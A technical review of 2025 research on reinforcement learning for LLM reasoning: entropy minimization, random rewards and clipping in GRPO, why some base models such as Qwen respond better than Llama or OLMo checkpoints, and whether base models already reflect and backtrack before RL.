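A line of research trains on entropy or confidence directly, and Chen and colleagues summarize several examples from 2025. Agarwal and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models to lower their own entropy and reported substantial gains with no check on the answers. Gao and colleagues (*One-shot Entropy Minimization*) reported gains from a single unlabeled question, and Prabhudesai and colleagues (*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*) from rewarding low-entropy rollouts. Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to many training runs in which accuracy $R$ rises as entropy $H$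 falls:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b, \qquad a > 0$$

The curve reaches its maximum, $b - a$, at zero entropy, so a model that becomes certain too early has no room left to improve.

These results would explain the gains from random rewards if clipping lowers entropy and lower entropy raises accuracy. However, the papers whose starting scores Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned include three that reward models for confidence.

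Chen and colleagues also found cases in which falling entropy and rising accuracy did not occur together. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on past AIME problems, which are harder than its usual training set. Over 20 passes through the data, entropy fell with the clip on, but accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. With the clip off, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse. In at least one of these runs, accuracy and entropy rose together.

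A distilled Llama also improved without clipping, with its MATH-500 score rising from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150 the gradients exploded and the score collapsed. This suggests that clipping mainly keeps training stable, as its inventors intended.

### Testing the misalignment model

Chen and colleagues base their own explanation, that stronger models gain more from random rewards, on a mathematical model of the mismatch between rewards and correct answers. It considers a group of $G$ answers, $n$ of them correct. Correct rewards would give the correct answers a total push, before division by the standard deviation, of

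$$n\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

They define the damage from random rewards as the difference between this ideal push and the one the correct answers actually get. The expected damage is also $n(G-n)/G$, with a variance of a quarter of that. With 16 answers in a group, the formula gives:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Expected damage | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
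| 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

The damage shrinks as the number of correct answers grows only when more than half are correct, though Chen and colleagues state this without that condition. Below half, the damage grows with the number of correct answers, and a model that gets 4 of 16 right loses exactly as much as one that gets 12 right. The formula alone therefore can't explain why strong models gain and weak ones do not.

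They add a theorem that does separate the two, by splitting the damage between groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones and groups where the reverse is true. For a stronger model, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers, but this is mostly because there are fewer wrong answers to reward.

A larger problem is that the formula measures only how much signal random rewards lose. The expected push from coin flips is zero, so the expected damage equals the whole ideal push. For example, when 12 of 16 answers are correct and the coin rewards 8, it rewards 6 correct answers and 2 wrong ones on average, and penalizes the same number of each. Losing a smaller signal does less harm, but it is still a loss, and the formula does not explain where a gain would come from.

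The variance is more useful, and it peaks when half the answers are correct. Chen and colleagues saw the largest swings in models that started near 50% accuracy and smoother curves in those that started near 70%. The formula also predicts small swings for very weak models, which fits the roughly flat results for OLMo 2 7B. That model started at 9.0% on MATH-500, although accuracy on that test is only a rough guide to accuracy on the training questions.

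Their experiments do suggest that a model's strength matters, whatever the reason. The distilled Llama and QwQ-32B improved even when they trained on the AIME problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, gained little on the usual training set, though it improved in the runs by Shao and colleagues.

### Random drift

If no consistent push explains the gains, the remaining explanation is accumulated chance. Each batch of coin flips moves the model a little, and thousands of small random movements can carry it far from where it began. Shao and colleagues describe the early phase of some random-reward runs as a "random walk". They suggest that some runs without clipping did well because noisy updates may accidentally reinforce useful patterns of reasoning.

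Drift can also explain why a model might stop changing after it has moved. Suppose all 16 answers to a question face the same choice, such as how to begin, and $N$ of them begin the same way. A bound in one of Chen and colleagues' proofs implies that the total push on that opening can't exceed $\sqrt{N(16-N)}$, which is 8 when half the answers share the opening and 3.9 when 15 do. When all 16 do, the pushes cancel exactly. The noise therefore fades as a habit becomes universal, so a model that has drifted into always writing code would tend to keep doing so.

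Tomihari's analysis suggests how random rewards for single answers could change a model's general habits. In the two models Tomihari measured, the internal representations of different texts pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 would mean identical directions). When representations are this similar, an update that makes a token more likely in one answer tends to make it more likely in others. A few chance rewards for answers that open with code could therefore make such openings more common on questions outside the batch. This may be how the run that rewarded about one answer in a thousand changed the model at all, but no experiment has tested it.

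Drift alone doesn't explain why accuracy would go up. Most random changes to a finely tuned system make it worse, so drift should lower a model's accuracy at least as often as it raises it. The mixed results from Chen and colleagues look like drift, but the consistent gains that Shao and colleagues saw with clipping on don't, unless something about Qwen2.5-Math-7B makes improvement more likely.

One possibility is that the model starts from an unusually bad position. Shao and colleagues tested it with five prompts before any training:

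| Prompt | MATH-500 | Answers the checker could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Sober Reasoning | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The default prompt scored lowest of the five, and almost any change to it helped, though Shao and colleagues note that random text doesn't always help. Perhaps small random changes to the weights help for the same reason, by disrupting whatever the default prompt makes the model do badly. Consistent with this idea, the successful runs by Chen and colleagues and the random-reward run in *Spurious Rewards* all finished near 70%, close to what the untrained model scored with filler text.

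If this is right, we learn more about the base model than about GRPO from training with random rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 would fail to improve because random changes to them seldom improve on what they already do.

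## Why does one base model respond to reinforcement learning and another not?

Base models also respond very differently to correct rewards. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on the same task with the same settings. Both started with low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. They attribute the gap to problem-solving habits that Qwen already had and Llama lacked.

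### Four habits and a number game

The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of search. There are 7,680 ways to combine four numbers (24 orders × 64 choices of operations × 5 placements of brackets), though many are equivalent.

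A model that notices each failure and keeps searching has a large advantage over one that stops after its first try. If each combination has a 2% chance of hitting the target, a model that tries 30 will succeed about 45% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{30}$, treating the tries as independent).

Qwen's answers became much longer at around step 30, and its accuracy rose with them. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for four habits in the answers:

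- Verification: checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking: giving up an approach that is failing and trying another.
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining: working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides it.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and reasoned backward from the goal far more often than Llama 3B did. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did these things more often than the 3B model but still seldom backtracked. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful answers, so a model that never backtracks is never rewarded for it.

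To test this, they fine-tuned the base Llama model before reinforcement learning on Countdown solutions that showed chosen combinations of the habits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the solutions. In a separate experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages.

| What Llama trained on first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
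| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Countdown solutions with all four habits | Matched Qwen |
| Solutions with the same habits but wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | About 30–35% |
| Web mathematics rich in the habits | Comparable to Qwen |
| Web mathematics with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

The result for wrong answers is the most surprising, because Llama had no correct solutions to copy. But a wrong Countdown solution still shows how to play the game by listing combinations, working them out and comparing them with the target. Placeholder text shows none of this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the habits. Countdown solutions written without any of the habits would have been a better control.

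The experiment with web mathematics comes closer to that control. Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to sort pages by whether they contained the habits and then rewrite both sets in the same question-thought-answer format. Both sets had the same number of tokens, so neither format nor quantity explains the difference. Pages with a lot of checking and backtracking may still differ in other ways, such as how fully they explain each step. The evidence is also limited to one game and models with 3 billion parameters.

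In the model fine-tuned on all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two, which presumably helped less in this game.

### Ten base models with one recipe

The contrast between Qwen and Llama is less sharp in a wider comparison. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to ten base models, using GRPO, correct rewards and the same training settings for each. They trained each model on about 8,000 problems. The table shows results for seven of the ten on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

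| Base model | GSM8K before | GSM8K gain | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | +53.8 | 4.2% | +11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | +39.5 | 13.6% | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 28.4% | +50.1 | 19.4% | +20.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78.6% | +13.4 | 43.6% | +27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.7% | +18.7 | 29.6% | +29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2% | +3.5 | 64.6% | +13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5% | +24.7 | 63.6% | +16.6 |

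Every model improved. Llama gained only 9.4 points on MATH-500 but 39.5 on GSM8K, so whether it appears to respond to reinforcement learning depends on how hard the test is. Mistral Small 24B gained more on MATH-500 than Qwen2.5-7B did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started 14 points higher in these tests than in Shao and colleagues', so its gain was 16.6 points rather than 29.1.

Harder training questions also had opposite effects on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral 7B did worse as the questions got harder, and training on the hardest set made its answers longer but no more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did better when trained on harder questions, while training on the easiest set made its answers shorter.

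One possible explanation is that in GRPO, a question has no effect when all its rollouts earn the same reward. Zeng and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts per question. If all questions were equally hard for a given model, a 4% success rate would produce a mix of right and wrong answers on about 28% of them. That share would be 97% at a 65% success rate and 64% at 88%. Mistral 7B would therefore learn from few of the hard questions, and Qwen2.5-7B would learn nothing from many of the easy ones.

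A strict format rule can cause similar trouble. In another test, Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any answer that lacked the required box, even if it was correct. Llama 3.1 8B wrote increasingly long answers and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, which could already follow the format, also ended up less accurate than it was when trained without the rule. A base model that looks unresponsive may therefore only be failing to format its answers as required.

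Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label habits in the models' answers to olympiad-level problems. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B had the habits from the start and changed little. In Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B, verification and enumeration (trying cases one by one) became three to four times as common. In Mistral Small 24B, verification and backtracking went from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%. This weakens Gandhi and colleagues' claim that a model must show the habits beforehand. However, nearly 0% may still be enough for reinforcement learning to build on, and an 8B model practising mathematics has more chances to show a habit than a 3B model playing Countdown.

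Fine-tuning first does not always help. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral Small 24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions before reinforcement learning. Its score rose quickly, then levelled off below the untouched base model's, and more fine-tuning lowered that plateau. The fine-tuned model also checked its work and enumerated possibilities less often. Claude's Countdown solutions had helped Llama even when their answers were wrong, but these short, correct solutions held Mistral back. Together, the results suggest that the style of reasoning in the examples matters more than their correctness, although the tasks and models differ.

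### Changing the base model with more mathematics

Researchers have also tried to turn a poor responder into a good one by changing its training data. *OctoThinker* (2025) found that during reinforcement learning, Llama tended to state its final answer too early and repeat itself. The researchers then gave Llama models additional mid-training on mathematical and reasoning text before reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments, they increased this text to 100 billion tokens, about 12,000 times as much as Gandhi and colleagues used, and the later gains from reinforcement learning grew with the amount.

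The paper concludes that mid-training on this scale can make Llama a suitable starting point for reinforcement learning. This result is good evidence that the difference between the families lies in their training data rather than in anything fixed about Llama. It doesn't show which part of the data is responsible, since 100 billion tokens of mathematics teach facts and methods as well as habits.

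Controlled experiments on artificial tasks can better separate the effects of each training stage. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, used reasoning problems generated from explicit basic operations, with solutions that a program can check step by step. Because the researchers generated the problems, they knew exactly what each model had seen. With the same total amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training. Models could apply their reasoning in rare contexts only if pretraining had included at least a little data from those contexts. It is uncertain how well the 10.8% figure applies to models trained on ordinary text.

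### How likely the right answer already is

Habits, knowledge and formatting all affect how often a base model earns a reward. Clay and colleagues tested how much that frequency matters by changing it directly. They chose one exact sentence as the target, the line about the box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*, and fine-tuned a copy of each base model to produce it more often. They then trained both the original and the copy with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for the exact line and 0 for anything else.

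| Model | Base model before | Base model after | Fine-tuned before | Fine-tuned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Clay and colleagues write that the 1.7B base model failed entirely, but it reached 10.0% in their figures. They also fine-tuned each model to avoid the line, and none of those versions learned it. The pattern fits what Fan Chen and others called the "coverage principle" in 2025, that pretraining helps later training mainly by giving good answers some probability.

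The numbers make sense given how often a group of answers contains at least one success. In a group of 16, a model with a 3.52% chance of producing the line in each answer does so at least once about 44% of the time, while a model with a 0.48% chance does so about 7% of the time. Each success also makes the next one more likely, so a small early difference can grow into a large one.

The starting probability doesn't determine the outcome, though. Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME problem whose answer is 117. It started at 3.9%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's 3.5% for the film quotation, but reached only 10.2% with a reward for the final answer. With a denser reward, in which another model gave partial credit for reaching any of five key steps, it reached 92.2%.

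This run trained and tested the model on a single problem, so it can't show that the model learned a method that would work on other problems. The five steps also came from a correct solution, so the reward supplied outside knowledge. But the run does show that a base model's failure to respond can be due to the reward as much as to the model.

In a separate experiment, Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depended on the training questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 everyday chat requests, it improved very little on MATH and got worse on AMC. A fine-tuned OLMo 3 model trained on 100 mathematics questions fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, while its scores on general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only two or three points.

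Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of questions make a model more certain of what it already does, which can help or hurt. But the narrow set had fewer questions than the broad one, so each of its questions came up about a hundred times as often. In explaining the effect, they also count the random rewards that likely answers receive but not the penalties.

### One model at 37 points in its training

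Comparisons between model families leave too many differences uncontrolled, so Mao and colleagues compared 37 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a single model, OLMo 2 7B. They took 25 from pretraining and 12 from the first 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Every checkpoint has the same architecture and number of parameters.

The experiment used 1,000 grade-school word problems generated from templates, with 200 of them kept for testing. Each run had 500 steps, with one question and four rollouts per step, and trained only a small set of added weights while the original weights stayed frozen. Every checkpoint went through four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards, for a total of 444 runs.

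The quantity they wanted to measure is reachability, which is how far a model can improve from its current state under fixed conditions:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the checkpoint, $J$ the test score and $B$ the training budget. $\mathcal{A}$ is a training procedure from an allowed set $\mathfrak{A}$, and $U$ stands for everything left to chance, such as which answers the model samples. Reachability is thus the best average score that any allowed procedure can produce. Nobody can try every procedure, so Mao and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the improvement from one of them, training on random rewards:

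$$\Delta_{\text{rand}}(\theta_0) = \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_{\text{rand},B}(\theta_0; U))\big] - J(\theta_0)$$

They chose random rewards because these contain no information about the answers. To prove this, they compare two training runs that use the same random draws but different answer checkers. The checker affects neither the rewards nor any other training decision, so both runs produce exactly the same model. Any gain must therefore come from the starting model, the questions and chance.

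Three checkpoints illustrate the stages they found:

| Checkpoint | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Their name for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pretraining | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | Dormant |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion) | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | Receptive |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | Autodidactic (self-taught) |

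Test scores before reinforcement learning poorly predict how much a base model will gain from it. Checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5%. With correct rewards, the four runs from the earlier checkpoint ended between 3.5% and 8.5%, and those from the later one between 16.5% and 55.0%. These ranges don't overlap, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky run.

Correct rewards start to work at different points in training for different tasks. At 462 billion tokens, they already raised the model to about 97% on a task that involved looking up invented facts in the question, but the model could barely learn arithmetic. On Python programming, correct rewards became consistently effective only in mid-training. In OLMo 3 7B, correct rewards also worked before random ones. SmolLM2 1.7B, a smaller model, never reached the stage where random rewards helped.

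Mid-training may have had a more specific effect than making the model "autodidactic". OLMo 2's mid-training data include GSM-style problems and the GSM8K training questions, so the model was trained on this kind of problem just before random rewards started to work. Testing on newly generated questions rules out recall of particular test answers, but not familiarity with this type of problem.

### Average runs and best runs

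The evidence for the self-taught stage is much weaker than the +26.8 suggests. Four of the eight runs from that checkpoint ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%, on average about 3 points below where they started. The individual scores from the other mid-training checkpoints show how unstable the effect is:

| Billions of tokens into mid-training | Score before | Mean gain, random rewards | Runs ending at 50% or above (of 8) | Best run |
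|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5% | +26.8 | 4 | 77.5% |
| 9 | 19.0% | +3.6 | 2 | 78.0% |
| 13 | 19.0% | −11.8 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 17 | 19.5% | −8.3 | 0 | 28.5% |
| 21 | 26.0% | +13.3 | 3 | 89.5% |
| 26 | 23.5% | −8.8 | 0 | 32.5% |
| 30 | 15.5% | +1.0 | 1 | 51.5% |
| 34 | 14.5% | +9.4 | 0 | 40.5% |
| 38 | 21.0% | +1.5 | 1 | 82.0% |
| 42 | 11.5% | +20.4 | 3 | 81.5% |
| 47 | 18.5% | +3.4 | 1 | 67.5% |
| 50 | 20.5% | −6.7 | 0 | 23.5% |

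The mean gain over all 96 runs is 3.7 points, but 40 runs ended above their checkpoint's starting score and 55 ended below it. Mid-training mostly changed how far a run can move, up or down. Of these 96 runs, 15 ended at 50% or above, compared with none of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints.

Mao and colleagues define reachability as an average. By that measure, four of the twelve mid-training checkpoints (those at 13, 17, 26 and 50 billion tokens) lost points under this procedure, and the one at 30 billion gained only one point. Their main charts instead show the best run from each checkpoint, which makes the stages look cleaner. Showing the best run also favours random rewards, because they had eight runs per checkpoint and correct rewards had four.

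Picking the best run also reintroduces the information about correctness that random rewards were meant to exclude. At 21 billion tokens, one run ended at 89.5% and another at 3.0%. A developer who saw only the random rewards could not tell these runs apart, and would need a test with known answers to find the good one.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that choosing among eight runs conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information about correctness, but they add that a few bits can change the score a lot, as in this example. They had also chosen the learning rate and another setting after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs from mid-training checkpoints. Only about 11% of those runs gained more than ten points.

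Many runs lost their gains before the end. Of the 96 runs, 35 reached 50% at a scheduled test, and 20 of those had fallen below 50% by step 500. In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues used correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones for the other 450. One run reached 90.5% by step 100 and ended at 3.0%.

### What the scoring program counted

The scores also depend on how the scoring program finds the answer. Under the main, lenient rule, the program looked for a number after the requested marker, then for other signs of an answer, and finally took the last number in the text. Under a strict rule that required the answer on its own line in the requested format, all 15 successful runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. These models gave correct numbers but did not put them in the requested format.

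The lenient rule causes a different problem for untrained models. Some of them answer the question and then invent another, so the program may pick up a number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the model started a new question, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored 41.5% instead of 2.5%. The one from early mid-training scored 14.5%, almost the same as before.

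Training with correct rewards raised the end-of-pretraining checkpoint's score from 2.5% to 82.0%, but if the checkpoint could already solve 41.5% of the problems, about half of that gain may have come from learning to stop. Mao and colleagues caution that they have not validated the alternative rule. Still, the "receptive" stage may partly describe a model that could already do the mathematics but didn't stop when it had finished. Badly measured starting scores were also a problem for Qwen.

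### The same answers and the same coin flips

Chen and colleagues proposed that stronger models gain more from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues tested whether this was enough to explain the difference by giving identical training material to two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training.

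Each checkpoint generated four answers to each of 500 questions. Both checkpoints were then trained on both sets of answers. Each answer's reward was random but the same for both checkpoints, and the added weights started at the same values. The procedure was repeated 16 times with new answers and new random rewards.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that trained on them | Mean gain | Best final score | Runs that gained more than 10 points (of 16) |
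|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | +0.6 | 9.5% | 0 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | +4.5 | 80.0% | 3 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | +2.9 | 14.0% | 2 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | +13.7 | 57.0% | 6 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. Within each pair, the coin flips had assigned rewards to exactly the same wrong answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the gap. The training rule in this experiment had no clipping, so gains from random rewards don't require it, at least for this model.

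A theoretical result by Mao and colleagues helps to explain why the learner matters. For fair coin flips, the average update is zero, but the spread of the updates depends on the model:

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{a_G}{G}\, F(\theta; x)$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the update computed from one group of $G$ answers, and $a_G$ is the average squared advantage. $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's probabilities for its answers to question $x$ react to small changes in the weights. The formula assumes that the model trains on its own answers, and it leaves out the adjustments a real optimizer makes, but it shows how the same coin flips can change one model a lot and another very little.

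Updates that average to zero can also change average behaviour. If the log-odds shift randomly up or down by 1, as in the entropy example, a model that is right 90% of the time falls to 86.4% on average. A model that is right 10% of the time moves to 23% or 4%, which averages about 13.6%. Random shifts help the weak model on average and harm the strong one, which may be part of why OLMo 3 fell so far from 86%. This is only an illustration, since a real answer involves many choices at once.

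The experiment has modest statistical support. Of the six tests Mao and colleagues planned in advance, only one was significant after they corrected for multiple testing. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more than the other checkpoint's, counting both gains and losses, when both trained on answers from the end of pretraining. The tests for larger gains were not significant.

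Under the alternative scoring rule, the mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to about 39%, while the checkpoint from the end of pretraining fell from 41.5% to between 21% and 29%. Although the mid-training checkpoint appeared to learn, it ended slightly below the other checkpoint's starting score.

### Questions made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues also asked how much the training questions contribute when the rewards carry no information. They took the checkpoint at 50 billion tokens of mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and trained it with random rewards on five kinds of input. They always tested it on the same set of real word problems. All but the last kind of input kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer.

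| Training input | Runs | Mean final score | Best run | Gained more than 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Word problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated general-knowledge questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens without the instruction | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

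Some runs on meaningless questions made large gains when the instruction was kept, but none did without it. Mao and colleagues conclude that the instruction can evoke useful behaviour even when there is no problem to solve, and that random updates sometimes strengthen that behaviour. But the average run with random tokens and the instruction ended 3 points below where it started. Even real word problems lowered the average score, so it is wrong to say that the instruction helped.

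The safer conclusion is that the instruction made the model more changeable. Half of the 32 runs with it moved by more than ten points in one direction or the other, compared with none of the 32 without it. That difference remains significant after correction for all 290 comparisons. The four gains with the instruction, against none without it, could easily be chance ($p = 0.125$). Some of the difference may also come from the random tokens, because only the set used without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve".

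The best run in the table scored 86.5% after training on general-knowledge questions, though it never used the requested answer marker. On a problem about a customer who buys 3 pages at \$8 each and pays \$84, it calculated a total of \$24 and change of \$60. Nothing in its training had rewarded that calculation, so it probably made better use of arithmetic it had learned earlier.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B were also trained with random rewards under the two random-token conditions, with eight runs each. With the instruction, four Qwen runs gained more than ten points, and Qwen's average rose from 44.3% to 50.8%. Even Llama improved in one run, from 25.5% to 64.0%, but three other runs dropped to 3% or less, and its average fell to 16.6%. Without the instruction, neither model gained more than ten points in any run.

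## Do base models reflect and backtrack before any reinforcement learning?

Much of the argument that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning rests on the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often partway through training. The name comes from an answer in which the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek attributed such reflection to the model's interaction with its training environment.

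According to this account, training created reflection, and reflection became common during training. Finding reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, would refute the first claim but not the second.

### Words, revisions and corrections

Researchers use "reflection" for at least three things. The first is a reflection marker, a word such as "wait" or "recheck", which is the easiest to count. The second is a revision, in which the model goes back and changes a step, and detecting one takes a reader or another model. The third is a revision that fixes a mistake, which many studies don't measure.

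A model can write words that suggest reflection without revising anything. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer to a question about the smallest multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89. The answer outlines a plan to try values of $k$ one by one and, after each failure, to "increase k and check again". This is an ordinary search, but a program that looks for "check again" will count it as reflection. DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Aha!" while adding up fractions with sines in their denominators. It had misread the question, taking the two angles in each fraction to be two degrees apart instead of one, and it used the word to introduce another identity.

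A model can also revise a step and still be wrong. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents one answer from Qwen2.5-1.5B as a representative case of spontaneous reflection. The problem is to find the first term of a sequence whose thirteenth term is 2016. Eight steps in, the model reconsiders how the terms are related, but it eventually answers 2 instead of the correct 504.

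Some revisions do help. On a question involving the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base stopped partway through a calculation and wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave the number of elements in the first $n$ rows as $(n+1)!/(2!\,(n-1)!)$, which is correct and equals 120 for 15 rows.

### The model that R1-Zero started from

That last answer comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the most direct test of DeepSeek's claim. A February 2025 pilot study by six of the same researchers, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, had found reflection before any reinforcement learning, but it tested base models from open attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, not the one DeepSeek used. In March, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested DeepSeek-V3-Base itself on 500 questions from the MATH training set, with DeepSeek's prompt template for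 R1-Zero and eight answers per question.

The study detected reflection by combining a search for phrases such as "recheck", "think again" and "go over the steps" with GPT-4o-mini's judgment of whether the model had reconsidered anything in each answer. The phrase list left out "wait" and "try again" because these often appear in answers with no real reflection. Omitting "wait", the word that made the aha moment famous, makes the count stricter than most.

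Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced "a decent amount of self-reflections". A base model might pick up this habit from chat-style data in its pretraining. That is a real possibility for the Qwen2.5 models, which answered every question even without a template. In the same test, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the six models and tended to continue the text instead, so it looks much more like a model trained on ordinary documents.

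The result shows that reflection was present but is a poor measure of how common it was, because a question counted if any one of its eight answers contained reflection. If a model reflected in 2% of its answers, about 15% of the questions would count ($1 - 0.98^8$). R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model.

The phrases differed by model family. Qwen2.5 models tended to use "check again" and "double-check", while Llama models often wrote "think again". The DeepSeek models never used "re-evaluate" or "verify again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data are responsible. If so, models learn how to reflect from their pretraining text.

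### Planted errors

DeepSeek-V3-Base has finished pretraining, so testing it can't show when reflection begins. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI (2025) tested 40 checkpoints from OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The six tests covered grade-school mathematics (two versions), general reasoning, trivia, predicting a Python function's input, and predicting its output.

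In one setting, the researchers took a correct solution and had a stronger model, usually DeepSeek-V3, introduce a small mistake that led to a wrong answer, such as doubling a starting number of apples or dropping the last step. They then gave the OLMo checkpoint the question and the flawed solution, followed by the cue "Wait,". In the other setting, they used the checkpoint's own wrong answer in place of the flawed solution.

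Across 240 combinations of 40 checkpoints and six tests, the checkpoints recovered from planted errors at least once in 231 and from their own errors at least once in 154. The criteria were lenient. One grade-school test had 9,070 solutions with planted errors, and a checkpoint needed only one correct answer among them to be counted as recovering. The team also counted every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the mistake, so a model that ignored the flawed solution and solved the problem from scratch would count.

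The trends over pretraining are more informative. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the logarithm of pretraining compute, where 1 is a perfect straight-line rise. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether an answer openly acknowledged an error.

| Test | Planted errors: accuracy | Own errors: openly acknowledged | Own errors: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
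| Python, predict the input | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Python, predict the output | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Grade-school mathematics, cleaned | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Trivia | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

As pretraining went on, the models admitted their own mistakes more often, but their success at fixing them rose much less consistently, and on trivia it barely correlated with the amount of pretraining. This is partly because the own-error tests contain only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly, which makes them hard. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that acknowledging an error and correcting it are separate skills, and that base models learn the first more readily.

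The team also tested whether the cue mattered. On the cleaned grade-school problems, they compared "Wait," with no cue at all and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed a weighted average:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

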